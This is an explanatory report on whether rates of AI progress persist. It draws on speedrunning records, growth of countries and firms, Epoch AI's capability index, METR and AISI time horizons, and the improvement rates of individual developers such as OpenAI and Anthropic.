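Competition slowed progress, contrary to one of the study's hypotheses. When more technologies competed in a market, each improved in smaller steps and after longer waits, which fits the idea that they were sharing a limited supply of money and researchers. Newer technologies improved faster than older ones.

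A single AI developer's record has the same shape, with a step at each release of a better model.

### Breaking records

In speedrunning, players compete to finish a video game as quickly as possible. Erdil and Sevilla (2023) studied it in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* because it has long, dated series of records, which AI benchmarks lack. They collected 1,731 world records in 25 categories, each a game with its own rules.

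Improvements shrank in a regular way. If Rₜ is the t-th record time in a category, their model is

log log(Rₜ/Rₜ₊₁) = α + β log t + ε

The t-th relative improvement is proportional to t^β, apart from random scatter. β averaged −0.93 when fitted to the first 50 records in each category. The tenth improvement was therefore typically about an eighth of the first, and doubling the number of past records roughly halved the next gain.

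To test this, Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to only the first ten records in each category and predicted the sizes of the 1,481 improvements that followed. The average error was 0.59 percentage points, compared with 0.77 for a forecast of no improvement. A third method averaged past gains and gave the most recent ones the most weight, as someone who believed in momentum might. Its average error was 0.68, even though it could use all earlier records for each prediction and its weights were chosen with hindsight. The difference between the shrinking-gains model and this average was not statistically significant on squared errors, which penalise large misses more heavily (p = 0.15).

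They also combined a model of shrinking gains with a forecast of when records would be broken. This combination predicted record times eight weeks ahead with an error of 3.2 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent when assuming that the record would stay unchanged.

Progress slowed over time in these data because gains per record shrank and records did not fall more often to make up for it. The time between records stayed about the same or grew slowly. If players made attempts at a constant rate and never improved, the waits would grow exponentially, since a record that one attempt in ten beats would stand for about ten tries and the next for about twenty. The actual waits grew much less than that, which suggests that players try more often, improve, or both.

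In a few games, slow progress suddenly became fast, breaking the pattern. Erdil and Sevilla left these breaks out of the model because there were too few to study. This omission is serious for anyone interested in AI, where the arrival of a new method matters most.

They then studied machine learning, using data on 1,552 improvements across 435 benchmarks up to November 2021. They measured gains in log-odds, kept the 254 benchmarks with at least three improvements, and held out the last improvement on each to test forecasts. Models in which gains shrink over successive improvements clearly beat a forecast of no improvement, with an error of about 17 per cent against 24 per cent. The gains shrank more slowly than in speedrunning (β = −0.57), so the tenth gain was still about a quarter of the first.

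The data did not settle whether the gains shrink by a power law or by exponential decay. Under a power law, each further halving of the gains takes longer than the last, whereas under exponential decay every record cuts the next gain by the same percentage and progress soon nearly stops. The power law had an error of 16.9 per cent and exponential decay 17.3, and Erdil and Sevilla judged the comparison too noisy to choose between them. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, a summary of the work, likewise claims no definitive evidence for a power law.

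The series were too short to distinguish a power law from an exponential decay. The fit used fewer than four improvements per benchmark on average, and no benchmark had more than 13. A power law with β at −0.57 puts the first four gains in the ratio 1, 0.67, 0.53 and 0.45. An exponential in which each gain is 23 per cent smaller than the last gives 1, 0.77, 0.59 and 0.46. Individual gains typically differed from the fitted curve by a factor of nearly three, which is much more than the difference between the two curves over four gains. The fiftieth gain would be a tenth of the first under the power law and almost nothing under the exponential.

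Both games and benchmarks are fixed targets, and AI developers move on to harder tests when the old ones leave little room for improvement. Gains on each benchmark can therefore shrink while an index that keeps adding new benchmarks rises at a steady rate.

### Countries and firms

Technologies don't hire staff or copy their rivals. Countries and companies do, and their growth persists even less.

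*Good Policy or Good Luck?* (Easterly, Kremer and colleagues, 1993) compared countries' economic growth in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s. The correlation between one decade's growth and the next was about 0.1 to 0.3. If the spread of growth rates stays the same, a country that beats the average by 2 percentage points a year in one decade should beat it by only 0.2 to 0.6 points in the next. Growth was no more persistent over longer periods. Among 115 countries, the rank correlation between growth in 1960–73 and in 1974–88 was 0.21. In a smaller group of countries, the correlation for 30-year periods going back to 1870 was 0.12.

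Errors in measured output could by themselves produce low persistence, as noisy test scores can. Easterly and colleagues checked for this by leaving a gap of one or more years between periods, so the periods no longer shared an endpoint. Persistence stayed the same or fell. The same check would work for AI developers if their records were long enough to allow such gaps.

Countries' characteristics changed too little to explain why their growth rates were so unstable. The characteristics that economists use to explain growth, such as education, had correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 from decade to decade. In one sample, the correlation between growth in the 1970s and growth in the 1980s was −0.05, while the correlation for growth predicted from policies and other characteristics was 0.63. Luck explained much of the difference. For example, growth in the 1980s was 0.85 percentage points faster when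 export prices rose relative to import prices by enough to add 1 per cent of GDP a year.

Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, found no persistence in companies' long-term earnings growth beyond chance. Some firms grew very fast for long periods, but they were rare, and stock analysts' forecasts were too optimistic and added little predictive power. Chance produces more long runs of fast growth than people tend to expect. If every firm had an even chance of above-median growth each year, about one in a thousand would achieve it ten years in a row, or about five firms in a market of 5,000.

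Research-intensive industries were a partial exception, with more persistent growth in operating performance. AI developers belong in that group, so the result for firms in general probably understates how long a good developer would keep up its pace.

### Where AI developers fit

The frontier of the whole AI field most resembles one of the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, because their series mostly track the costs of a whole industry and know-how accumulates in both cases. A single developer's lead over its rivals is more like a country's growth relative to other countries. Company earnings are the least similar, because competition can reduce a firm's profits while its products keep improving.

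Easterly and colleagues offered two explanations for their results. One is that shocks matter more than national characteristics for long-run growth. The other is that technology that spreads worldwide sets the long-run growth rate for every country, while national characteristics determine how rich each country is relative to the others. Relative incomes were very stable, with a correlation of 0.92 between 1960 and 1988. The second explanation fits AI well because AI developers also draw on shared methods. If the same logic holds, a well-run developer could stay ahead for years without improving any faster than the companies behind it.

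Copying is much quicker in AI, though. Poor countries can stay poor for generations, whereas the leading models in Ho and colleagues' data were only months apart, so a developer's margin is more likely to return to trend than a country's.

Any such correlation among leading AI developers is fragile because there are so few of them. In the sample of 115 countries, five economies (Botswana, Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan) accounted for half of the already low correlation. With only a handful of developers, one could determine the whole result. A sample of today's leaders also leaves out developers that had a fast year and then faded, much as Farmer and Lafond's sample leaves out technologies that stopped getting cheaper.

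The correlation of 0.24 to 0.45 in technology costs also doesn't carry over directly to AI benchmark scores. Part of it may come from averaging costs over a year, whereas a benchmark score is a snapshot of one model, and noise in such snapshots lowers the correlation.

The biggest difference between AI and these other technologies may be in the inputs. Farmer and Lafond note that production of most of their technologies grew roughly exponentially for long stretches, so their steady trends come from industries that kept expanding. AI has been expanding too, but if the computing power used to train frontier models kept growing about fivefold a year for 20 years, the longest horizon in the main backtests, it would multiply by nearly 100 trillion. Growth will have to slow long before then, and records from industries that kept expanding are a poor guide to what will happen to AI progress when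 it does.

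## Whether the frontier as a whole keeps its rate

The AI frontier rose by about 8 ECI points a year from late 2021 to spring 2024, and by about 15 a year after that. The pace seems to have changed once and then held, which is different from fast years leading to more fast years.

### The break of April 2024

Epoch AI dated the change using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept only those that set a record on release, which left 17 points, and fitted a line that bends once:

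ECI = a + bt + d × max(0, t − t*)

Here t is the date and t* is the breakpoint, the date when the slope changes. The slope is b before the breakpoint and b + d after it, and the two lines must meet there. Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates for t* and chose the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a slope ratio of 1.85.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using AIC and BIC, two scores that reward close fit and penalise extra parameters. Both scores favoured the bent line, by a factor of 13.5 on AIC and 5.7 on BIC. Across 2,000 resamples of the data, the bent line scored better 90 per cent of the time on AIC and about 80 per cent on BIC.

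That is fairly good evidence of a speed-up, but the size of the speed-up is uncertain. The 90 per cent interval for the slope is 6 to 11 points a year before the break and 13 to 18 after it, and the interval for the ratio of the two slopes is 1.3 to 3.1. Only six of the 17 records came before the break, and four of those came in the few months up to March 2022, when few benchmarks covered each model. Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, scores 104, with an interval from 82 to 110.

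The date is also odd, because OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the fitted break and just outside its interval, which ends in August. Two features of the analysis may have made the estimated date earlier. The two fitted lines must meet, so the fit can represent a sudden jump only as a steeper line that starts earlier. The data also listed Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 points in May 2024, but in a later edition the May version scores 127.2 and only the September version reaches 132.7.

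The fit does not show that the change was abrupt either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves and found that some with gradual acceleration also forecast well.

### The pace since the break

In the newest data, which Epoch AI took on 1 September 2026, the frontier has risen in a straight line at 14 points a year since September 2024. The earlier fit's slope of 15.5 points a year included the jump that came with the first reasoning models. The new line starts after that jump, so the lower slope is not evidence of a slowdown.

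The records set in 2026 allow a simple test of the earlier fit. Gemini 3 Pro, the last record-holder in the 2025 analysis, scores 153.1 in the newer edition. Adding 15.5 points a year from its release in November 2025 gives 161.7 for 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that day, set a record of 162.5. The slope from before the break would have given 157.7.

The frontier has also shown no sign of returning to its old trend line. GPT-4 Turbo, released the day after the fitted break, scored about 127. At the old rate of 8.3 points a year from there, the frontier would have reached 145 by June 2026, 17 points below the actual record.

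No model in the September data had beaten Claude Fable 5, so the record was almost 3 points below Epoch AI's trend line. That gap is only about ten weeks of progress, and an ordinary wait between releases is enough to explain it. The public index also might not show a new acceleration at first. According to The Indian Express, METR found an acceleration at Anthropic that came largely from unreleased models.

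### How one break imitates momentum

A single lasting change of pace can make successive rates look correlated, and the ECI frontier is an example. In the newer edition, the frontier rose by 0, 2.6, 7.8, 10.9, 7.6 and 7.4 points in the six half-years from mid-June 2023 to mid-June 2026. The autocorrelation of these gains is 0.41, which looks like momentum, but the standard error is about as large.

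The correlation drops to −0.38 if the first two half-years are measured against their own mean and the last four against theirs. Unrelated rates would give about −0.31, because correlations in series this short are biased downward. The break between the two periods therefore accounts for all of the apparent momentum. The fastest half-year, with 10.9 points, was followed by one with 7.6, slightly below the average of 8.4 for the last four.

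Six numbers are too few to rule out some real persistence, and they are sensitive to the choice of dates. OpenAI released o1, which raised the record by 6 points, on 17 December 2024. If the half-year had ended three days later, the gains of 7.8 and 10.9 would have been 13.9 and 4.8.

### What forecasters could have seen coming

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to scores up to September 2024 and used it to predict the next year's scores. They deliberately chose a hard starting point for the forecast, just as reasoning models arrived, but the predictions were only slightly too low.

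The miss is larger on Epoch AI's longer series. A straight line through the nine records from December 2021 to May 2024 rises by 8.3 points a year and reaches 141 in September 2025, when the actual record was 150. The forecast is therefore 9 points too low, which is about seven months of progress at the newer pace. It also benefits from hindsight, since these scores come from a fit that includes later results.

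To test how soon such a change could be detected, Ho and colleagues ran their method on artificial data in which capabilities suddenly started to improve faster. The method fits a bent line to the frontier and reports an acceleration if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one passes a threshold. When noise was moderate and the acceleration affected every model, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising noise from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average.

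The method detects accelerations quickly but raises many false alarms. Its false-alarm rate averages 38 per cent and ranges from 14 to 54 per cent, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. If one period in ten contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct at the average false-alarm rate.

On the historical data, the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year, a ratio of 1.95. This is below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set, so the method would not have detected the largest known change in the frontier's pace, even with more than a year of hindsight.

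### Time horizons over three windows

METR's time horizons seem to show progress getting steadily faster. In January 2026, METR published doubling times of about 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

The three rates come from overlapping windows, not successive periods. All three windows include the models of 2024 and 2025, and each later start only removes some of the slower early years. One fast period at the end is enough to produce the whole sequence.

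Growth was uneven over shorter periods. METR's estimated time horizon hardly grew between the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4, from 3.5 to 3.6 minutes. It then rose to 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 117 days on average, and to 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 that November, doubling every 113 days. The rise to 60 minutes probably included both a pause and a sudden jump, since the record on METR's older tasks did not move from November 2023 until June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than doubled it.

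Like the ECI, the time horizon barely grew for a while after GPT-4, then grew quickly. It does not show growth that keeps getting faster. The last figure is rough, because METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which alone would allow a doubling time from 76 to 182 days.

Changing the test also changed the measured rate. The January figures came from a new version of the task suite, which grew from 170 tasks to 228. On the old suite, the doubling times were 165 days since 2023 and 109 since 2024. On the new one, METR's estimates for the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which made the line between them steeper. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. A forecaster who compared the old figure since 2023, 165 days, with the new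 one, 131, could easily have mistaken the revision for a speed-up.

The scale probably exaggerates the 2024 burst as well, because the frontier crossed most of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian identified between 2 and 30 minutes that year. METR's data therefore support the ECI break less strongly than a second, separate measure normally would.

Later readings don't point to another large change. In May 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used METR's data to calculate a doubling time for software tasks at 80 per cent success. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives it as 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview included. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update from November, that these capabilities are getting harder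 to measure.

### When the latest rate was too slow

AISI's own tests show how badly even an up-to-date trend can fail. It estimates time horizons at 80 per cent success for cybersecurity tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. Experts provided timings for over a third of the tasks and estimates for the rest. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text it reads and writes, to keep results comparable over time.

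In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. AISI then tested Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the two models performed well above both trends.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a cyber horizon of 16 minutes. By GPT-5.5's release the following April, that horizon would have grown to 29 minutes if it doubled every 8 months, or 43 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. GPT-5.5 exceeded both projections, succeeding every time on five of the six tasks that take experts more than eight hours.

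The February trend had looked solid because the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5 months when AISI left out one model at a time. That check shows whether an estimate depends on a single past model, but not whether the next model will follow the trend.

The tests were too easy to measure how far above the trend the two models were. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and both models solved nearly all the long ones. AISI said it was unclear whether the two results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. If it was a jump, a forecaster who switched to an even shorter doubling time would now overestimate future progress.

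### The latest rate against the longest series

A forecaster can extend either the most recent rate or the average rate over the whole record. The table compares the forecasts that each would have given at the time. For the ECI, the long-run rate is the slope of a straight line through all the records since December 2021, and the latest rate is the gain over the previous 12 months. For METR's horizon, the long-run rate is the 7-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, and the latest rate is the 4-month doubling time that they thought might have begun in 2024.

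| Forecast | From the longest series | From the latest rate | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ECI gain, June 2024 to June 2025 | 8.3 points | 6.5 points | 16.4 points |
| ECI gain, June 2025 to June 2026 | 10.4 points | 16.4 points | 15.0 points |
| METR horizon in November 2025, starting from 60 minutes in February | 146 minutes | 284 minutes | 320 minutes |

Neither method predicted the break. In the first year, the latest rate was too low by 9.9 points and the long-run slope by 8.1. Afterwards, the latest rate adjusted at once and was only 1.4 points too high, while the long-run slope was still 4.6 points too low because it included the slow years. The difference was larger for time horizons, where the forecast from the longest series was less than half the actual value.

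Which method forecasts the ECI better overall depends on the edition of the data. The table uses the 2025 edition for everything except the final outcome. In the newer edition, which dates Gemini 1.5 Pro's high score to September 2024, the ECI gained 2.6 points in the year to June 2024 and 18.7 in the following year. Extending the latest rate would have given a forecast 16 points too low for the year to June 2025 and almost 4 points too high for the year after. Over the two years, it would have done worse than using the long-run slope.

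Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts of technology costs. For the AI frontier, recent data has been more useful since 2024 because the average pace changed and the change lasted, but this is evidence from only one break. If the pace changes again, in either direction, forecasts based on the latest rate will again miss badly.

The latest benchmark rate may already overstate progress on practical work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam points to data on OpenAI's internal research tasks. The length of task that AI could complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extending METR's chart would predict. This is a good reason not to treat benchmark horizons as a measure of useful work. It is weaker evidence that the frontier has slowed, because employees choose which tasks to give to AI and may hand over messier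 ones as the models improve.

Small differences in slope produce large differences in forecasts within a few years. Ho and colleagues forecast capabilities for October 2028 by extending the average slope of their whole series, 0.55 units a year, for three years. Using their slope since the break, 0.689, would raise the forecast by 0.42 units. Under their conversion to time horizons, that increase makes the forecast horizon almost five times as long.

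## Whether developers keep their rates

Several companies have taken turns advancing the AI frontier since 2024. To predict any one company's progress, a forecaster needs to know whether a developer that has recently improved faster than its rivals will keep doing so. So far, the leading developers have maintained high capability levels much more reliably than high rates of improvement.

### Changes of lead

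OpenAI held the ECI record from March 2022 to February 2024. The record then changed hands seven times in 21 months, according to Epoch AI's scores up to December 2025. OpenAI lost it once to Anthropic and three times to Google, and regained it after each of the first three losses. The median time in the lead was 111 days, and Google's lead in April 2025 lasted a week.

Although OpenAI often lost the record, it never lost it for long, and it held the record on 84 per cent of the days between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

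Some of these changes were too small to mean much. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.8 points, but the interval for its score ran from 118 to 131. Google's lead in the summer of 2024 probably disappears in the newer edition of the index, which moves Gemini 1.5 Pro's high score from May to September.

The lead kept passing between developers in 2026. Anthropic held the record in June with Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI took it back in September with GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI scores at 167.

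### Gaps in level and gaps in pace

One developer can have better models than another for years without improving any faster. If F(t) is the leading rival's level at time t, a developer with a lasting gap of d points has the level

L(t) = F(t) − d

If the developer also gains k more points a year than the rival, its level is

L(t) = F(t) − d + kt

Suppose the developer is 5 points behind a rival that gains 15 points a year. If the developer also gains 15 points a year, it stays four months behind. If k is 3, so that it gains 18 points a year, it catches up after 20 months and is 10 points ahead after five years. One year's margin over the field would help predict the next year's only if the difference in pace lasted.

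The table shows each developer's best score at the end of the year, from Epoch AI's 2025 edition. The author calculated the gains and lags, using the frontier's pace of 15.5 points a year to convert the lags from points to months.

| Developer | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Gain in 2024 | Gain in 2025 | Months behind the record, end of 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Google | 114.6 | 132.3 | 154.0 | 18 | 22 | 0 |
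| OpenAI | 125.8 | 142.3 | 152.0 | 16 | 10 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 119.2 | 134.1 | 149.9 | 15 | 16 | 3 |
| xAI | – | 130.4 | 147.4 | – | 17 | 5 |
| Alibaba | 112.0 | 129.3 | 145.3 | 17 | 16 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | – | 125.5 | 144.7 | – | 19 | 7 |
| Mistral | 118.2 | 128.2 | 134.9 | 10 | 7 | 15 |
| Meta | 113.6 | 127.7 | 132.7 | 14 | 5 | 16 |

OpenAI started far ahead and was still near the top two years later, but it gained less than Google, Anthropic or Alibaba. Its lead over Anthropic shrank from 6.6 points to 2.1.

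Among the six developers with figures for both years, those that gained more in 2024 also tended to gain more in 2025, with a correlation of 0.71. With only six developers, the correlation would have to reach 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Much of it also comes from Meta and Mistral, which gained little in either year compared with the rest. Without them, the correlation is 0.41. If OpenAI had released o1 two weeks later, in January 2025, the correlation for all six would have been 0.58.

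Google's gain in 2024 is also overstated. Its score for the end of 2023 comes from PaLM, a model from April 2022, because the data contain no better Google model from before 2024.

### Catching up and falling behind

OpenAI's competitors have become much quicker to match its records. By Epoch AI's dates, Anthropic took almost 12 months to match GPT-4 but only five to match o1, OpenAI's best model at the end of 2024. Google's delay fell from 14 months to under four, and xAI's fell from 21 months to seven. Google passed GPT-5 after about three and a half months, and Anthropic came within a tenth of a point of GPT-5's score a week later.

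A single release can eliminate most of a developer's lag. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved Anthropic from about six months behind the record to about two weeks behind. Measuring Anthropic's rate across that date would show a surge, but measuring from the day after would show a gain of 1.4 points over the next three months.

xAI's recovery was more dramatic. In early April 2025, its best model was nine months behind the record. Three months later, Grok 4 was one month behind. A forecaster who expected that pace to continue would have put xAI far in front by the end of the year, but the 2025 edition contains no better xAI model after Grok 4, and the company slipped back to five months behind.

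Meta took 16 months to match GPT-4 and had not matched o1 a year after o1's release. At the end of 2024, Meta and Mistral were each about 14 points behind the record, slightly further than Alibaba but closer than DeepSeek. During 2025, Alibaba cut its gap by a third and DeepSeek by almost half, while Meta's gap grew to 21 points and Mistral's to 19.

Margins therefore don't always return to zero. The developers that kept up have tended to converge on the leader, but a developer can also drop out of the group. Its lag at a given time is a poor predictor of whether it will drop out.

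### Why rates converge

Rivals copy methods quickly. DeepSeek-R1 came out about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, used the same general approach and scored 4 points higher than o1-preview. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its own extended thinking, followed in February 2025. If one company's discovery speeds up everyone within half a year, the discoverer improves faster than its rivals for up to half a year and then loses that advantage, even though the discovery keeps producing gains.

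Staff moves probably have the same effect. A researcher who joins a rival knows what worked and, just as usefully, what failed, so the rival can skip experiments that the first company had to run.

A developer with more computing power than its rival can stay ahead without improving faster. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computing power adds 10 points. A developer that always has twice as much computing power as its rival stays 3 points ahead, but both gain at the same rate if their computing power grows by the same factor each year. To gain 5 points a year more than the rival through computing power alone, the developer would have to multiply the ratio of its computing power to the rival's by 3.2 every year, or by 32 over three years. Few companies could sustain that against well-funded rivals.

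The same arithmetic explains how a company drops out. If its computing power stops growing while its rivals' grows fourfold a year, it falls behind them by 6 points a year from that cause alone.

### OpenAI's gains by half-year

OpenAI has the longest record near the frontier. Its best ECI scores at six-month intervals from 14 March 2023 were 125.8, 125.8, 125.8, 136.6, 142.7, 150.0, 157.9 and 167. These scores come from several editions of the index, but the editions differ little where they can be checked. For example, the 2025 edition has 136.4 and 142.3 for the fourth and fifth scores.

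The gains are 0, 0, 10.8, 6.1, 7.3, 7.9 and 9.1 points. By the author's calculation, the correlation between each gain and the next is 0.15 over all seven gains and −0.27 over the last five. Chance alone would give about −0.14 and −0.2, with standard errors of about 0.38 and 0.45, so neither correlation differs detectably from zero.

Small differences in release dates can change both figures. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini two days before the end of the third half-year. If it had released them a week later, the best score at that point would have been GPT-4o's, at about 129, and the two correlations would have been 0.32 and −0.57.

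Each of the last four gains is larger than the one before, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI is speeding up. Four unrelated numbers fall in rising order only once in 24 times, but these four were picked out only because they rise. The pattern also depends on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release 11 days before the last half-year ended. No earlier OpenAI model had beaten Claude Fable 5's 162.5, so without Astra the final gain would have been at most 4.6 points.

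OpenAI's series also provides little evidence about whether a developer can keep a *margin* over the field. OpenAI held the record at five of the first six dates, so its gains were largely the frontier's gains. Its two slow half-years at the start and faster pace afterwards mostly reflect the acceleration that Epoch AI found in the frontier as a whole.

Anthropic's public scores look much less even. At the same half-yearly dates from September 2023 to September 2025, they rose by 7.4, 3.4, 11.6 and 2.2 points, and the correlation between each gain and the next was −0.73. With four gains, chance alone would give a correlation of about −0.25, with a standard error of 0.5, so this result isn't firm evidence of alternation either. The pattern may only reflect when models were released, if half-years with a big new model tend to be followed by half-years without one.

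### Anthropic's own index

Anthropic publishes a more detailed record of its progress in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which applies Epoch AI's method to a different set of benchmarks. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few benchmarks link the internal and public results, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores.

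To measure acceleration, Anthropic takes each model's best-scoring configuration, such as its highest reasoning effort, and keeps only the models that advanced the company's own frontier. It then fits a bent line, as Epoch AI did for the whole frontier, and calculates the slope ratio.

Anthropic's frontier AECI score had been rising in a nearly straight line. The company's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports a fitted slope of 13.6 points a year for eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend.

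Converting this jump into a change of pace is much harder. Anthropic tried three breakpoints, at the three models before Mythos Preview, and got slope ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. A simplified version of the calculation explains the wide range. If the new line leaves the old one T years before Mythos Preview and has to climb 5.8 points above it by the release date, then

slope ratio = 1 + 5.8/(13.6 × T)

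The ratio is 1.4 if the breakpoint is a year before release, 2.2 if it is at Claude Opus 4.5, a little over four months before release, and 3.6 if it is at Opus 4.6, two months before. The jump is the same size in each case, but a later breakpoint divides it by less time, which raises the ratio. A breakpoint the day before release would give a ratio of over 150.

The 5.8 points are also uncertain. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, leaving few with which to estimate its score precisely. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could make the jump look larger or smaller. When Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models to check the result, the bend remained, but its size varied significantly.

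### After the jump

If Mythos Preview started a faster trend, Anthropic's later models should have moved further and further above the old line. If the jump was a one-off, they should have stayed about 6 points above it.

Each system card comes with a new fit of the whole index, so the table pairs each model with an earlier one from the same fit.

| Model | Month in 2026 | AECI | Earlier model in the same fit | Difference |
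|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 155.5 | Mythos Preview, 158.3 | −2.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 | Mythos Preview, 158.9 | +2.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 162.1 | Mythos 5, 161.3 | +0.8 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | 162.0 | Mythos 5, 159.5 | +2.5 |

Mythos 5, which came 63 days after Mythos Preview, gives the clearest test. At the old slope, the score would have risen from 158.9 to 161.3 in that time, and Anthropic measured exactly 161.3. A slope ratio of 1.86 would have produced 163.3, and a ratio of 4.3 would have produced 169.0. Anthropic concluded that progress was following the same trend as before, shifted up by the one jump.

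METR independently tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, where the model generally beat an early version of Mythos Preview. METR considered the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, although the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

Mythos 5.1 continued the pattern, with Anthropic putting it 2.5 points above Mythos 5 after about 12 weeks. Over the two steps, Anthropic's best released model gained 4.9 points in the 147 days after Mythos Preview, or about 12 points a year, slightly below the old slope of 13.6. Anthropic now describes the jump as a one-time event that raised the whole trend line.

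This is the best reading of the scores, but they don't rule out a milder acceleration. If progress had continued at 1.86 times the old slope, Mythos 5.1 would have scored about 167 in the latest fit, which is within the 95 per cent interval for its score (158 to 169).

The published intervals may also be too narrow. Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks. If no benchmark repeats within a refit, the subsets overlap so much that their scores vary less than scores from separate sets of benchmarks would. For a simple average, the spread would be about half the real sampling error. The agreement between successive models is better evidence against a new slope than any one interval.

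Comparing scores from different cards is misleading because the revisions to scores are as large as the gaps between successive models. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 in a later card than Opus 5's, and the fit in that later card put Opus 5 at 160.7, 1.3 points behind. Opus 5 had scored 162.1 in its own card, so comparing the two cards would wrongly suggest that Anthropic made no progress over the summer.

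### Which models count

Anthropic sells its models in tiers, and the date of the jump depends on which tier a forecaster follows. The company's best score jumped in April 2026, when Mythos Preview opened a new tier above Opus. The Opus tier did not jump then, as Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, scored only about 1 point above the old trend line, within its margin of error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports a score 1.4 points higher than Opus 4.7's on the same tests. The two models came out six weeks apart, so the Opus tier was improving at about 12 points a year.

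According to Anthropic, Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the trend, so someone who followed only Opus would have seen no acceleration in April or May and a sharp one in July. By then, the company's best models had returned to their usual pace.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, describes it as the most capable Sonnet so far but no advance on the company's frontier. Earlier progress in this cheaper tier was uneven. On the public index, successive Sonnet models gained 4.1 points in four months, 7.5 in the next four, 0.7 in the next three and 4.1 in the following four. The best-model series also switches between tiers. During 2025, Anthropic's top public score passed from Sonnet to Opus, back to Sonnet and then to Opus again.

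A tier is a brand, so a developer can keep its name while changing the size or cost of the model behind it. Tiers are therefore useful for predicting what customers will get at a given price, but they are a poor measure of how fast the developer's research is advancing.

A tier's speed-up can also appear at different times on different tests. Anthropic measures how often its models can turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The success rate was 1.2 per cent for Opus 4.7, 8.8 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 52.4 per cent for Opus 5. In log-odds, the rate rose by 2.1 in about six weeks and then by 2.4 in about eight. On this test, the Opus tier was already improving quickly in May, when its AECI was still on trend. Mythos 5 reached 88.4 per cent, far above Opus 5, though their AECI scores are statistically indistinguishable.

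Anthropic's slope ratio favours the best models because it counts only those that advance the frontier. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 therefore had no effect on it, although both were evidence that much of the company's work was still progressing at its old pace. The rule is also hard to apply when scores are close. Opus 5 had the highest AECI to date, but its card treats it as a non-frontier model because its lead over Mythos 5 was so small. The later card for Mythos 5.1, however, calls Opus 5 the previous frontier.

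Internal use before a model's announcement also affects the comparison. Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The old trend line was 1.6 points lower on that date than at the announcement, so if the early version was already as good as the final one, it was about 7.4 points above trend. A fair comparison would also need internal dates for the earlier models, which may have had similar delays before they were announced.

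The Mythos 5.1 card also mentions two models from Anthropic's August risk report that the company doesn't plan to release. METR's higher estimate of Anthropic's pace doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that released models are back on a parallel line, because METR's estimate relies largely on unreleased models. A forecast of what customers will be able to use should probably be based on the released models, but a forecast of Anthropic's research needs to include the unreleased ones.

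### Explaining the jump

Mythos Preview's high score may have been luck, since a model can do unusually well on one set of tests, and the tests measure ability poorly at the top of the range. But luck specific to one model should disappear with the next, and Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 all stayed well above the old trend line. A bias in Anthropic's choice of benchmarks could have raised all four scores, because the same internal tests play a large part in each.

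Claude Fable 5, the generally available version of the model behind Mythos 5, set the record on the ECI, a public index, in June. This makes it less likely that the jump was just a product of Anthropic's internal tests.

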